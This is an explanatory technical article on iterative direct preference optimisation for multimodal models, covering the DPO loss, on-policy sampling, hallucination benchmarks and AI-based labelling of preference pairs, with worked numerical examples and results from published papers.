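# Iterative direct preference optimisation for multimodal models

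## Hallucination, preference pairs and the DPO loss

Iterative direct preference optimisation (iterative DPO) is a way of training multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, video or audio as input and answer in text. In each round of training, the current model answers a set of prompts, a labeller (a person, another model or a fixed rule) decides which answers are better, and an update makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. Researchers use it mainly to reduce hallucination, which is content in an answer that the image or other input contradicts or does not support. The method uses a loss function from 2023, designed to train text-only language models on pairs of answers, and collects new pairs as the model changes.

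### How an image reaches the language model

Models that read still images typically have three parts (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*). A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A connecting module maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the image vectors and the user's prompt as context.

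LLaVA, an open model from 2023, connects a pretrained CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna with only one linear layer. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) reused this design in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. LLaVA learnt to talk about images from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues, while text-only instruction sets run to over 100 million examples. GPT-4 wrote those dialogues from captions and object locations, without access to the images, so some of the training data was wrong. Work on hallucination usually tests LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, which pairs a language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters with an encoder of about 0.4 billion. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) still reports results for it.

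Sun and colleagues give an example of hallucination. The image shows a motorcycle parked at the side of a road with nobody on it. Asked about the rider's gender, LLaVA replied, "The person riding the motorcycle in the image is a woman." A version with more fine-tuning said the rider was a man. Both answers are wrong, though they are fluent and plausible for a picture of a motorcycle.

Longer descriptions contain more of these errors. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) paid people to correct answers to 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Wrong objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, wrong positions 20.3%, wrong numbers 16.5% and wrong attributes 10.0%; the rest were wrong actions and miscellaneous errors. Human checkers found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of answers from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model. In one case, it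 mentioned an exhaust, a hood and a bottle, which all suited the scene but were not in the picture.

### From preference pairs to a loss

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy demonstrations, so the training data contain no answers marked as wrong. Yu and colleagues attribute hallucination to this lack of negative examples. Preference pairs supply them. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt and image, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the motorcycle, the chosen response might be "Nobody is riding it" and the rejected one "The rider is a woman."

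Sun and colleagues describe their model as the first multimodal one to go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. To collect such pairs, they paid about 3,000 dollars for 10,000 human comparisons. They trained a reward model to predict the comparisons, then ran PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm) to raise the predicted reward. The procedure needs four networks at once: the policy (the model in training), a reward model, a value model and a copy of the original policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

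Write $x$ for the text prompt, $m$ for the image and $y$ for the response. The policy $\pi$ gives each response a probability $\pi(y\mid x,m)$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy against which DPO measures how far the policy has moved. The starting point is the same goal that PPO pursues, high reward without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,m,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x,m)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,m)\big]$$

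The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution:

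$$\pi_r(y\mid x,m)=\frac{1}{Z(x,m)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,m,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x,m)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting the solution into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x,m)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_r]$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi_r$, which confirms the solution. The best policy is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. A response that the reference model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very large, which is one reason for the later argument for fresh data.

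Nobody can compute $Z$, since it sums over every possible response. The trick is to turn the formula around and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,m,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)}+\beta\log Z(x,m)$$

Then comes an assumption about the labels. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, makes the probability that a labeller picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ depend only on the difference in reward: $\sigma(r(x,m,y_w)-r(x,m,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give even odds; a difference of 1 gives 73%. Both responses answer the same prompt about the same image, so $\beta\log Z(x,m)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Fitting the policy to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

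$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,m)}\right)\right]$$

The average is over the preference pairs, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights. The image enters only as part of the prompt, and no term measures whether the answer would change if the image did. Yang and colleagues add a term that compares the original image with a distorted copy.

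The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount fixed by the prompt, so $Z$ can be left out. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used the implicit reward to choose between answers. They averaged the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model over the tokens of each candidate and picked the best one.

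Numbers make the loss easier to read. Before the first update the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss on any pair is $\log 2=0.693$. Suppose that after some training, with $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratio is $+2$ for the chosen motorcycle answer and $-3$ for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, which gives a margin of 0.5:

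$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[2-(-3)]\big)=-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. For this pair the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378. It shrinks further as the margin grows, so training focuses on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly or barely separates. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

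However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −2 for the good answer and −7 for the bad one would give the same margin and the same loss of 0.474, even though the policy would then be less likely than the reference model to give the good answer.

### On-policy and off-policy data

The DPO loss does not specify where the two responses come from. They can be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model about to be updated, or off-policy, meaning taken from another source such as human answers, a stronger model's rewrites or an old version of the policy. The procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline is on-policy in this sense, since it samples both responses from the reference model, which is also where training starts. They add that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets. If the model that generated such a dataset is unavailable, they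 advise fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference model.

Papers use the term "on-policy" differently, in ways that can mislead. In reinforcement learning, data stop being on-policy as soon as the policy changes. By that standard, iterative DPO is on-policy only for the first step of each round. The RLAIF-V recipe uses 4,000 prompts a round, at most two pairs per prompt, four passes over the pairs and batches of eight, which allows up to 4,000 updates before the model samples again. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) nevertheless classes iterative DPO as "an on-policy method", presumably because the model generates new samples each round.

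Yang and colleagues call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold $\epsilon$, whoever wrote it. A correction by GPT-4V may start off-policy and become on-policy once fine-tuning has made it likely enough, and their method includes such a fine-tuning step before DPO, much as Rafailov and colleagues advise for borrowed datasets. The threshold is awkward to apply literally because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 100-token answer whose tokens each had probability 0.8 has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, even if the model has just produced it.

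*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines off-policy data by origin and timing, as data that external models generate before training. The two definitions conflict on reference answers from existing datasets. If such an answer was already in the model's fine-tuning data, Yang and colleagues count it as on-policy, while Yu and Xu's group treat ground-truth answers as typical off-policy material. A claim that "on-policy data work better" can therefore mean two different things.

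### The loop and its origins in text-only models

With those terms in place, the whole method fits in five lines:

```
for each round t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    sample n responses from model M[t-1] for each image and prompt
    have the labeller score them; keep chosen/rejected pairs as D[t]
    starting from M[t-1], minimise the DPO loss on D[t] against a frozen reference
    save the result as M[t]
```

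One-shot DPO runs only the fourth line, on a dataset fixed before training. The loop does not specify how many responses to sample, who labels them, when to stop, or which model serves as the reference. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical treatment of text-only training, resets the reference to the current policy every round, so the implicit reward restarts from zero.

The practice of collecting fresh feedback predates DPO. Sun and colleagues note that earlier work on text models had repeatedly collected new human judgements to prevent reward hacking, where a policy gets high scores from the reward model without producing responses that people rate as better. They decided against this for their multimodal model because new human labels were costly and might not make the reward model much better at spotting visual errors. Instead, they gave the reward model captions and reference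 answers to work from.

The DPO version appeared in text-only research at the end of 2023. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a soft margin to extend the Cringe loss, a method for learning from single responses marked good or bad, to pairs. They reported better results than PPO and DPO on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction following, and found that repeated rounds of training were important to the improvement. They then repeated DPO in the same way and called the result Iterative DPO.

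A month later, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) removed the outside labeller. A single language model wrote several candidate answers to each prompt, then scored them using a second prompt that told it to act as a judge. After three rounds of training, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. It also became a better judge. Those competitors are long obsolete, and the paper's lasting contribution was showing that the labels need not come from a person or a stronger model.

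The third source is Guo and colleagues' *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), in which an AI labeller supplies preferences during training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues cite that paper as the model for the loop in *RLAIF-V*, which they adapted to images with little change. In each round, they select a batch of prompts with images, sample several answers from the latest model, score them with an open-source multimodal model, and run DPO on the resulting pairs. Yu, Xu and colleagues use the same cycle, calling its stages rollout, hallucination judgement and alignment, and repeat it until the model converges.

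### Three benchmarks

Most claims about these methods rest on three tests: Object HalBench, AMBER and MMHal-Bench. Each measures something different, and one has two parts that papers often report separately.

Object HalBench asks for detailed descriptions of 300 photographs drawn at random from the validation set of COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Yu, Yao and colleagues put it in its common form by adding eight differently worded prompts and using ChatGPT to pull the objects out of each description. Earlier practice matched words exactly; they found ChatGPT more accurate. A comparison with COCO's labels then gives two rates:

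- The response-level hallucination rate is the number of responses with at least one false object, divided by the number that mention any COCO object. Some papers call it CHAIRs.
- The mention-level rate, or CHAIRi, is the number of false object mentions divided by all mentions of COCO objects.

Lower is better for both. *RLAIF-V* reports scores of 54.5% and 27.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B without preference training. Object HalBench cannot detect a wrong colour, count or position, or an invented object outside the 80 categories. Object errors were the largest group among the human corrections in *RLHF-V*, but still under half, so a model could do very well on Object HalBench and still make most of the other mistakes.

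Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built a broader test that needs no language model as judge. It has 1,004 images, taken from COCO's unlabelled test set and the photo site Unsplash, with human annotations covering 337 kinds of object. In the generative half the model gets one instruction per image, "Describe this image." A standard language toolkit extracts the nouns, and the scorer discards any noun outside AMBER's object vocabulary. For each description the main measures are:

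$$\mathrm{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|\text{mentioned}\cap\text{present}|}{|\text{mentioned}|}\qquad \mathrm{Cover}=\frac{|\text{mentioned}\cap\text{present}|}{|\text{present}|}$$

Hal is 1 if the description mentions any false object and 0 otherwise. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of absent objects the annotators thought a model might imagine from the scene. Suppose an image has ten annotated objects and a description names six objects, one of them false. CHAIR is 1/6, or 16.7%, Cover is 5/10, or 50%, and Hal is 1.

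Cover is included because a model can avoid errors by saying less. When Wang and colleagues cut descriptions off at different lengths, coverage and hallucination rose together. Of the nine models they tested, GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR and the highest Cover. Yet its Hal, the share of descriptions containing any hallucination, was 30.7%, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL, which covered far less of each image. A fall in Hal reported without Cover may only reflect shorter answers.

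The discriminative half of AMBER consists of 14,216 yes/no questions: 4,924 on whether an object exists, 7,628 on attributes and 1,664 on whether two objects touch. The correct answer to every existence question is no. Wang and colleagues compute precision, recall and their combination, F1, on the questions whose correct answer is no. They also compute accuracy on all the questions, so that a model cannot score well by always answering no. They found the opposite bias in LLaVA-1.5, which answered yes 71.0% of the time. The overall AMBER score is the average of F1 and one minus CHAIR.

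Two papers that report AMBER results may not use any of the same metrics. *RLAIF-V* gives accuracy and F1 on the yes/no questions, while Yang and colleagues emphasise the hallucination rate in the descriptions. CHAIR scores are also calculated differently across benchmarks. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that AMBER averages the scores of individual descriptions, while Object HalBench pools all the object mentions. If one description has one false object out of two and another has none out of eight, averaging gives 25% and pooling gives 10%. Automatic object extraction adds noise, since the toolkit can mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit or extract "water" from "water bottle".

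MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues introduced, is the smallest of the three and the closest to real use. It has 96 images from Open Images, each with one open-ended question, covering eight question types and twelve object categories. Sun and colleagues chose questions that the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA answered incorrectly. GPT-4 compares the model's answer with a human-written answer and a list of objects in the image, then scores it (higher is better) and judges whether it contains a hallucination. Papers report the average score and the share of answers with hallucinations.

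The judge is the weak point, because GPT-4 works from text that leaves out much of the picture. Sun and colleagues reported that the benchmark agrees well with human evaluation, but Yu, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from such text, and used human annotators for that part. In a later check for *RLAIF-V*, people agreed with the benchmark's scores on 85 of 100 comparisons between models. The judge's version may matter too. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) specifies gpt-4-0314, a snapshot from March 2023, and its scores may not be comparable with those from a newer judge. The benchmark also scores only 96 answers per model, so one answer moves the hallucination rate by about a point. For a model near 50%, the sampling error alone is roughly ten points either way at the 95% level, so a lead of three or four points on MMHal-Bench is weak evidence that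 one method beats another.

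## Sampling candidate responses from the current model

All the preference pairs in a round come from answers that the current model samples, so an error can become a rejected response, or a correct answer a chosen one, only if it appears among those samples.

### Prompts and images

*RLAIF-V*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, uses prompts from seven datasets, including COCO, collections of film and landmark images, and three sets of questions about pictures, one of which requires reading text in the image. It also adds requests for long descriptions. Yu, Xu and colleagues needed prompts with reference answers, because their labeller compares each response with one. They took 4,200 prompts from the RLHF-V dataset, after removing duplicates, and 3,400 from VLFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons.

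Description prompts in training resemble those of Object HalBench, so they probably help more there than on the short questions of MMHal-Bench.

### Temperature and truncation

If a model always picks its most probable next token (greedy decoding), it gives the same answer every time and there is nothing to compare. The candidates therefore come from random sampling, which has two common controls. Temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities $p(i)$ for the next token:

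$$p_T(i)=\frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "blue" 0.2, sampling at temperature $T=0.5$ changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. At $T=2$, they become 0.67 and 0.33.

Truncation removes very unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, a common form, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. Even a small chance of sampling a bad token adds up over a long answer. If 1% of the probability at each step belongs to nonsensical tokens, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

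Temperature and truncation both involve a compromise. A low temperature makes the candidates nearly identical, so few prompts give a useful contrast. If the temperature is high, the rejected answers contain mistakes the model would seldom make in normal use, and training uses updates to suppress them. Sampling with truncation or with $T \neq 1$ also changes the policy's distribution, so even "on-policy" data can differ somewhat from what the unaltered policy would produce.

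### Why both responses come from the same model

DPO makes the chosen response more probable as a whole, including its length, vocabulary and layout. If a person wrote every chosen answer and a model wrote every rejected one, the policy could lower its loss by imitating the person's style without getting better at reading images. Style would be a confounder because it would differ between chosen and rejected answers along with the quality that training is meant to improve.

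Yu, Zhang and colleagues use what they call a deconfounded strategy. One model writes all the candidates for a prompt, with the same input and decoding settings but different random seeds. The two responses in a pair then come from the same distribution and tend to share a style, so truthfulness accounts for more of the difference between them.

Longer descriptions tend to contain more errors, so the more truthful of two samples is often the shorter one, even when both come from the same model. To counter this length bias, the RLAIF-V procedure drops pairs with a very short chosen response until the average length difference is below one word.

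Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested the strategy on prompts from the RLHF-V dataset, whose preferred answers are human corrections of model output. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in three ways:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Object HalBench, response level (%) | Object HalBench, mention level (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the model | Sampled from the model | 10.1 | 4.7 | 80.1 |
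| Human-written | Sampled from the model | 25.7 | 11.8 | 73.3 |
| Human-written | Original RLHF-V response | 28.5 | 12.3 | 76.4 |

Replacing only the chosen responses with human-written ones raised the response-level hallucination rate from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the human answers were of higher quality and the preference labels more accurate. The researchers suspect that the human text introduced superficial patterns that the model learnt instead of truthfulness.

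That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of style. The policy was probably also less likely to generate the human answers, and DPO has trouble promoting responses that the reference model rarely gives. None of the original responses in the RLHF-V dataset came from LLaVA-1.5-7B. About two-thirds came from Muffin and the first LLaVA, whose scores across the eight MMHal-Bench question types barely correlated with those of LLaVA-1.5 (−0.09 and −0.08). These correlations are rough because each type has only 12 questions.

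Another result from the same group helps to separate the two explanations. They trained four other models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the pairs that OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, had generated in its first round. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. Taking both responses in a pair from the same model therefore seems to bring some benefit even when the data are off-policy, as they were for these four models. However, OmniLMM's errors resemble those of LLaVA-1.5, with a correlation of 0.81 on the same test, so the data may have suited LLaVA-1.5 unusually well.

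### Dropping prompts with no contrast

When all the candidates come from one model, even the best may be wrong, a problem that human-written answers mostly avoid. The labeller in *RLAIF-V* counts false claims, so it can choose a description with two false claims over one with five. DPO then raises the probability of the whole chosen description, including the two false claims.

Yu, Xu and colleagues sample five candidates per prompt and use a trained classifier to estimate the probability that each contains a hallucination. They keep a prompt only if at least one candidate scores below 0.5 and at least one scores 0.5 or higher. They use the candidate with the lowest probability as the chosen response and the one with the highest as the rejected response. The filter removes prompts whose candidates all appear to contain hallucinations, because training would reinforce whichever hallucination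 was in the chosen response. It also removes prompts whose candidates all appear to be free of them, because training would make a truthful answer less likely.

To measure the effect of the filter, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without it, using the standard DPO loss both times. The results below also include the original model and the model after the first round, which used reference answers as the chosen responses:

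| Model | Object HalBench, response level (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.00 | 0.61 |
| After round 1 | 48.67 | 0.50 |
| After round 2, with filter | 13.67 | 0.34 |
| After round 2, without filter | 19.00 | 0.65 |

On Object HalBench, the unfiltered second round still brought most of the improvement. On MMHal-Bench, it returned the model to about where it had been before the first round. The gap between 0.34 and 0.65 is about 30 of the benchmark's 96 answers, too many to attribute to sampling error in the test. The results may differ between the benchmarks because MMHal-Bench consists of questions that the original LLaVA got wrong. On similar training prompts, the model would often produce five wrong answers, and an unfiltered procedure reinforces errors in such cases.

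The comparison removes both kinds of prompt together, so it does not show whether the all-hallucinated or the all-clean sets did more harm. Removing the filter also nearly doubled the training data. If the number of passes stayed the same, the model trained on unfiltered data received nearly twice as many updates, and some of the damage may have come from longer training.

### The shrinking yield

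As the model improves, the filter discards more prompts. Suppose each response contains a hallucination with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ responses contain one with probability $p^N$, and all are clean with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of a usable, mixed set is therefore:

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B begins with a hallucination rate of about 55% on Object HalBench, and the best model from Yu, Xu and colleagues reaches about 12%. With five samples per prompt, the yield is 93% at $p=0.55$ but only 47% at $p=0.12$, so a batch of 4,000 prompts would give about 3,700 pairs at the higher rate and 1,900 at the lower. Nearly all the prompts lost at the lower rate have five clean answers. Taking ten samples raises the yield at that rate to 72%.

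The ranking rule in *RLAIF-V* needs only a difference in score, so it can use a set of answers that are all wrong to different degrees. A set with no false claims can't be ranked because every answer scores the same, so usable sets become similarly scarce once the model is good.

The independence assumption makes these figures too optimistic. Five answers about the same image are all affected by how difficult that image is. A clear photograph of a dog may produce five correct descriptions, while a cluttered kitchen may produce five that mention the same nonexistent kettle. Because $p^N+(1-p)^N$ is convex in $p$, variation in difficulty between prompts always lowers the yield below the figure for the average $p$.

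The loss can be large. Suppose the model fails 90% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and 3.3% of the time on the rest. The average failure rate is still 12%, but five samples now give a mixed set for only 18% of prompts, and ten samples for 32%. If the model always answers some prompts correctly and always fails on the others, extra sampling doesn't help.

The data from Yu, Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion, though not precisely. Their model had a hallucination rate of about 50% on both benchmarks at the start of the second round, and at that rate the formula predicts a loss of only 6% of prompts. If removing the filter nearly doubled the data, the filter was discarding almost half. Their prompt counts suggest a smaller loss, 16%, since they collected 7,600 prompts and used 6,400. Both figures are above 6%, although the hallucination rate on the training prompts may have differed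 from the benchmark rates.

A later round therefore needs more samples per prompt, more prompts or harder images to produce the same number of pairs. Generating more samples takes substantial compute. For the 7-billion-parameter model in *RLAIF-V*, collecting and labelling the data took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, while training took 6 hours. The filter also favours prompts that the model answers inconsistently. Prompts that the model always gets wrong provide no training signal, though they may need correction most.

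Labelling errors also matter more as the model's real errors become rare. If a labeller wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, a set of five correct answers to the same prompt will appear to mix correct and incorrect answers 41% of the time. For a set of ten, the figure is 65%. Sampling more answers in a late round can therefore produce many pairs in which both answers are correct.

### Sampling sentence by sentence

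Instead of comparing whole answers, a method can compare possible next sentences. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, call their version SENTINEL. They found that invented objects become more common later in a description, and that removing them from the second sentence made them less common in the sentences that followed. Their procedure therefore builds a description one sentence at a time:

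1. Given the image, the prompt and the text so far, the model samples several candidates for the next sentence and stops each one at the full stop.
2. Two object detectors check the objects each sentence mentions. The procedure ignores objects on which the detectors disagree.
3. A clean sentence and a hallucinated one form a preference pair, with the text so far as part of the prompt.
4. The clean sentence joins the text, and the process repeats until the description ends.

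When preference pairs contain whole answers, a description with one false sentence and five true ones can become the rejected response, and DPO then lowers the probability of all six sentences. SENTINEL avoids most of this problem because the two responses in each pair are identical up to the sentence being compared.

Sampling one sentence at a time can also produce more pairs from the same amount of generated text. Suppose a description has six sentences, each with an independent 12% chance of containing a hallucination. About 54% of descriptions would then contain at least one, which is close to LLaVA-1.5's starting rate. Five full descriptions give at most one chosen-rejected pair under the rule of Yu, Xu and colleagues. Five candidates for each of the six sentences require the same amount of text and give 2.8 pairs on average, though each pair covers only one sentence.

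Peng and colleagues tested adding different kinds of sentence to the text in step 4. With clean sentences, training reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.3%. With the model's own greedy sentences the rate fell to 8.6%, and with hallucinated sentences to 14.3%. The greedy sentences are closest to what the model would normally write, but they did not give the best training data. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination varied less, at 14.6% with clean sentences, 15.6% with greedy ones and 18.6% with hallucinated ones.

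They also had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in each pair, so that both shared a style that was not the model's own. The Object HalBench rate rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%, a difference of one or two of the 300 descriptions. In the *RLAIF-V* experiment, where only the chosen side changed, the rate more than doubled. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that a style mismatch within the pair does more harm than an unfamiliar style on both sides.

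Peng and colleagues use the word "iterative" in SENTINEL for the growing text within a description, not for repeated rounds of DPO. They sample from the original LLaVA-1.5 and train for one epoch, on 8,600 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter model. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL as inspired by on-policy training but lists it among methods that learn from offline preference data. The same procedure could run again on the updated model.

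SENTINEL's hallucination rate on Object HalBench is 4.3% after one round, compared with 7.8% for RLAIF-V after four, in the same table of results. SENTINEL has an advantage on this benchmark because its detectors check for the kind of error the benchmark counts. On AMBER the two are nearly level, with hallucinations in 14.6% of SENTINEL's descriptions and 15.7% of RLAIF-V's. Comparisons across papers are less reliable. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, who developed RLAIF-V, report 10.5% for its 7-billion-parameter model on Object HalBench, while Yu, Xu and colleagues report 14.67%.

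## Labelling the responses with another model

Each round needs thousands of preference labels for new answers, so researchers usually have another model do the labelling. But that model can misread images too.

### Counting false claims

Yu, Zhang and colleagues designed the labelling step of *RLAIF-V* for open models, which were poor at grading long answers. They expected such models to do better at checking one fact at a time. The procedure handles each candidate answer as follows:

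1. A text-only language model splits the answer into separate factual claims. Its instructions tell it to leave out opinions.
2. The language model turns each claim into a yes/no question.
3. The labeller, a multimodal model, receives the image and one question at a time. The procedure records the probability that its reply is "yes" and the probability that it is "no".
4. If "no" is more probable than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.
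5. Any two answers to the same prompt with different scores can form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen response.

The first two steps use Llama 3 8B, a small open model that the researchers fine-tuned on 2,000 examples from its 70-billion-parameter version. The labeller for LLaVA-1.5-7B is LLaVA-NeXT, a later 34-billion-parameter model from the same family.

As an invented example, take a photograph of a woman in a green coat at a bus stop. She is holding a closed umbrella, and a bicycle leans against the shelter. The policy's first answer is: "A woman in a green coat is waiting at a bus stop. She is holding an open umbrella, and a bicycle leans against the shelter. The scene feels lonely." The labeller might give these probabilities:

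| Question | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a woman waiting at a bus stop? | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| Is the woman's coat green? | 0.93 | 0.05 | Accepted |
| Is the woman holding an umbrella? | 0.90 | 0.08 | Accepted |
| Is the umbrella open? | 0.31 | 0.64 | Rejected |
| Does a bicycle lean against the shelter? | 0.88 | 0.09 | Accepted |

The answer scores −1. The remark about loneliness has no effect, because the first step removes it.

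A second answer begins with the same words but continues "with a dog. The dog is brown." The labeller rejects both claims about the dog, so this answer scores −2. A third answer stops after "bus stop" and scores 0. Three pairs are possible: the third answer over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the second.

The example shows some limits of counting. The penalty is two points for the imaginary dog, because the answer mentions its colour, and one point for the umbrella error. The third answer scores best even though it leaves out the umbrella and the bicycle, because the score does not penalise omissions. The length filter described earlier partly offsets this preference for short answers.

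Negative statements are another weak point. The instructions for step 2 keep words such as "no" and "not", so "There is no car" becomes "Is there no car?" A reply of "no" could then mean either that the claim is false or that there is no car.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the percentage of rejected claims instead of the number. Adding safe, true statements improves an answer's score under the percentage rule, so two false claims out of twelve (17%) would beat one out of four (25%). People agreed with 83.3% of the pairs produced with percentages and 96.7% of those produced with counts. After training, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 27.1% with percentages and 13.3% with counts.

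### Agreement with people

To measure the value of splitting, Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared it with a single overall score, for which the labeller read the whole answer and a long list of criteria. They also tried a smaller labeller, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM, and existing GPT-4V ratings from the VLFeedback dataset. They trained on the same amount of data each time:

| Source of labels | Agreement with people (%) | Object HalBench, response level (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
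|---|---|---|---|
| Claim splitting | 96.7 | 20.6 | 80.5 |
| One overall score | 66.7 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| Claim splitting, smaller labeller | 90.0 | 33.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4V ratings (VLFeedback) | 92.3 | 37.9 | 72.8 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B starts with a hallucination rate of 54.5% on Object HalBench, so training on the overall scores had almost no effect. The labels' agreement rate of 66.7% is weak evidence that they carried useful information, because the measure counts a pair as agreement whenever people consider the chosen response at least as good as the rejected one, including ties. If 30% of pairs were ties, a labeller that chose at random would score 65%.

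The agreement figures probably come from a small sample. The three rates for RLAIF-V's own pairs equal 29, 20 and 27 out of 30, and the 83.3% for percentage scoring equals 25 out of 30. If the evaluators judged only 30 pairs per method, the larger labeller beat the smaller one by two pairs, which could easily be chance. Splitting beat the overall score by nine pairs, which is less likely to be chance. The three methods rank in the same order on hallucination rate, which was measured on 300 descriptions per model.

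The test of splitting responses into claims also changed what the labeller judged. The overall score covered both helpfulness and truthfulness, but the claim count covered only truthfulness, so some of the improvement may come from asking the labeller a narrower question.

The result of training depends on more than label accuracy. GPT-4V's labels matched human judgements slightly more often than OmniLMM's did, but training on them led to a higher hallucination rate. This may be because the responses in VLFeedback came from 12 other models, so the pairs were off-policy for LLaVA-1.5 and could mix writing styles.

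A labeller can also be useful even if it is unreliable at describing images. LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated in 12.6% of its own Object HalBench descriptions, while the 7-billion-parameter model trained on its labels hallucinated in 10.5%. Labelling involves answering questions about single details, such as "Is the umbrella open?", whereas writing a description gives the model many chances to add something plausible but false. For the same reason, a model can label its own answers, as OmniLMM did in the 12-billion-parameter version of RLAIF-V.

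### When the chosen response hallucinates

In the bus-stop example, one possible pair has the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. The label is correct because the first answer contains one false claim and the second contains two, but the chosen answer still wrongly describes the umbrella as open.

DPO then reinforces the error. The two responses begin with the same words, so raising the probability of those words in the chosen response cancels out lowering it in the rejected one. But the update makes the open umbrella more probable, because it appears only in the chosen response, and the dog less probable, because it appears only in the rejected one.

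A relative ranking allows this because it sets no minimum standard for an acceptable answer. By the earlier formula, all five samples contain a hallucination 5% of the time when the failure rate is 55% and 59% of the time when it is 90%, and in those cases even the best of the five contains one.

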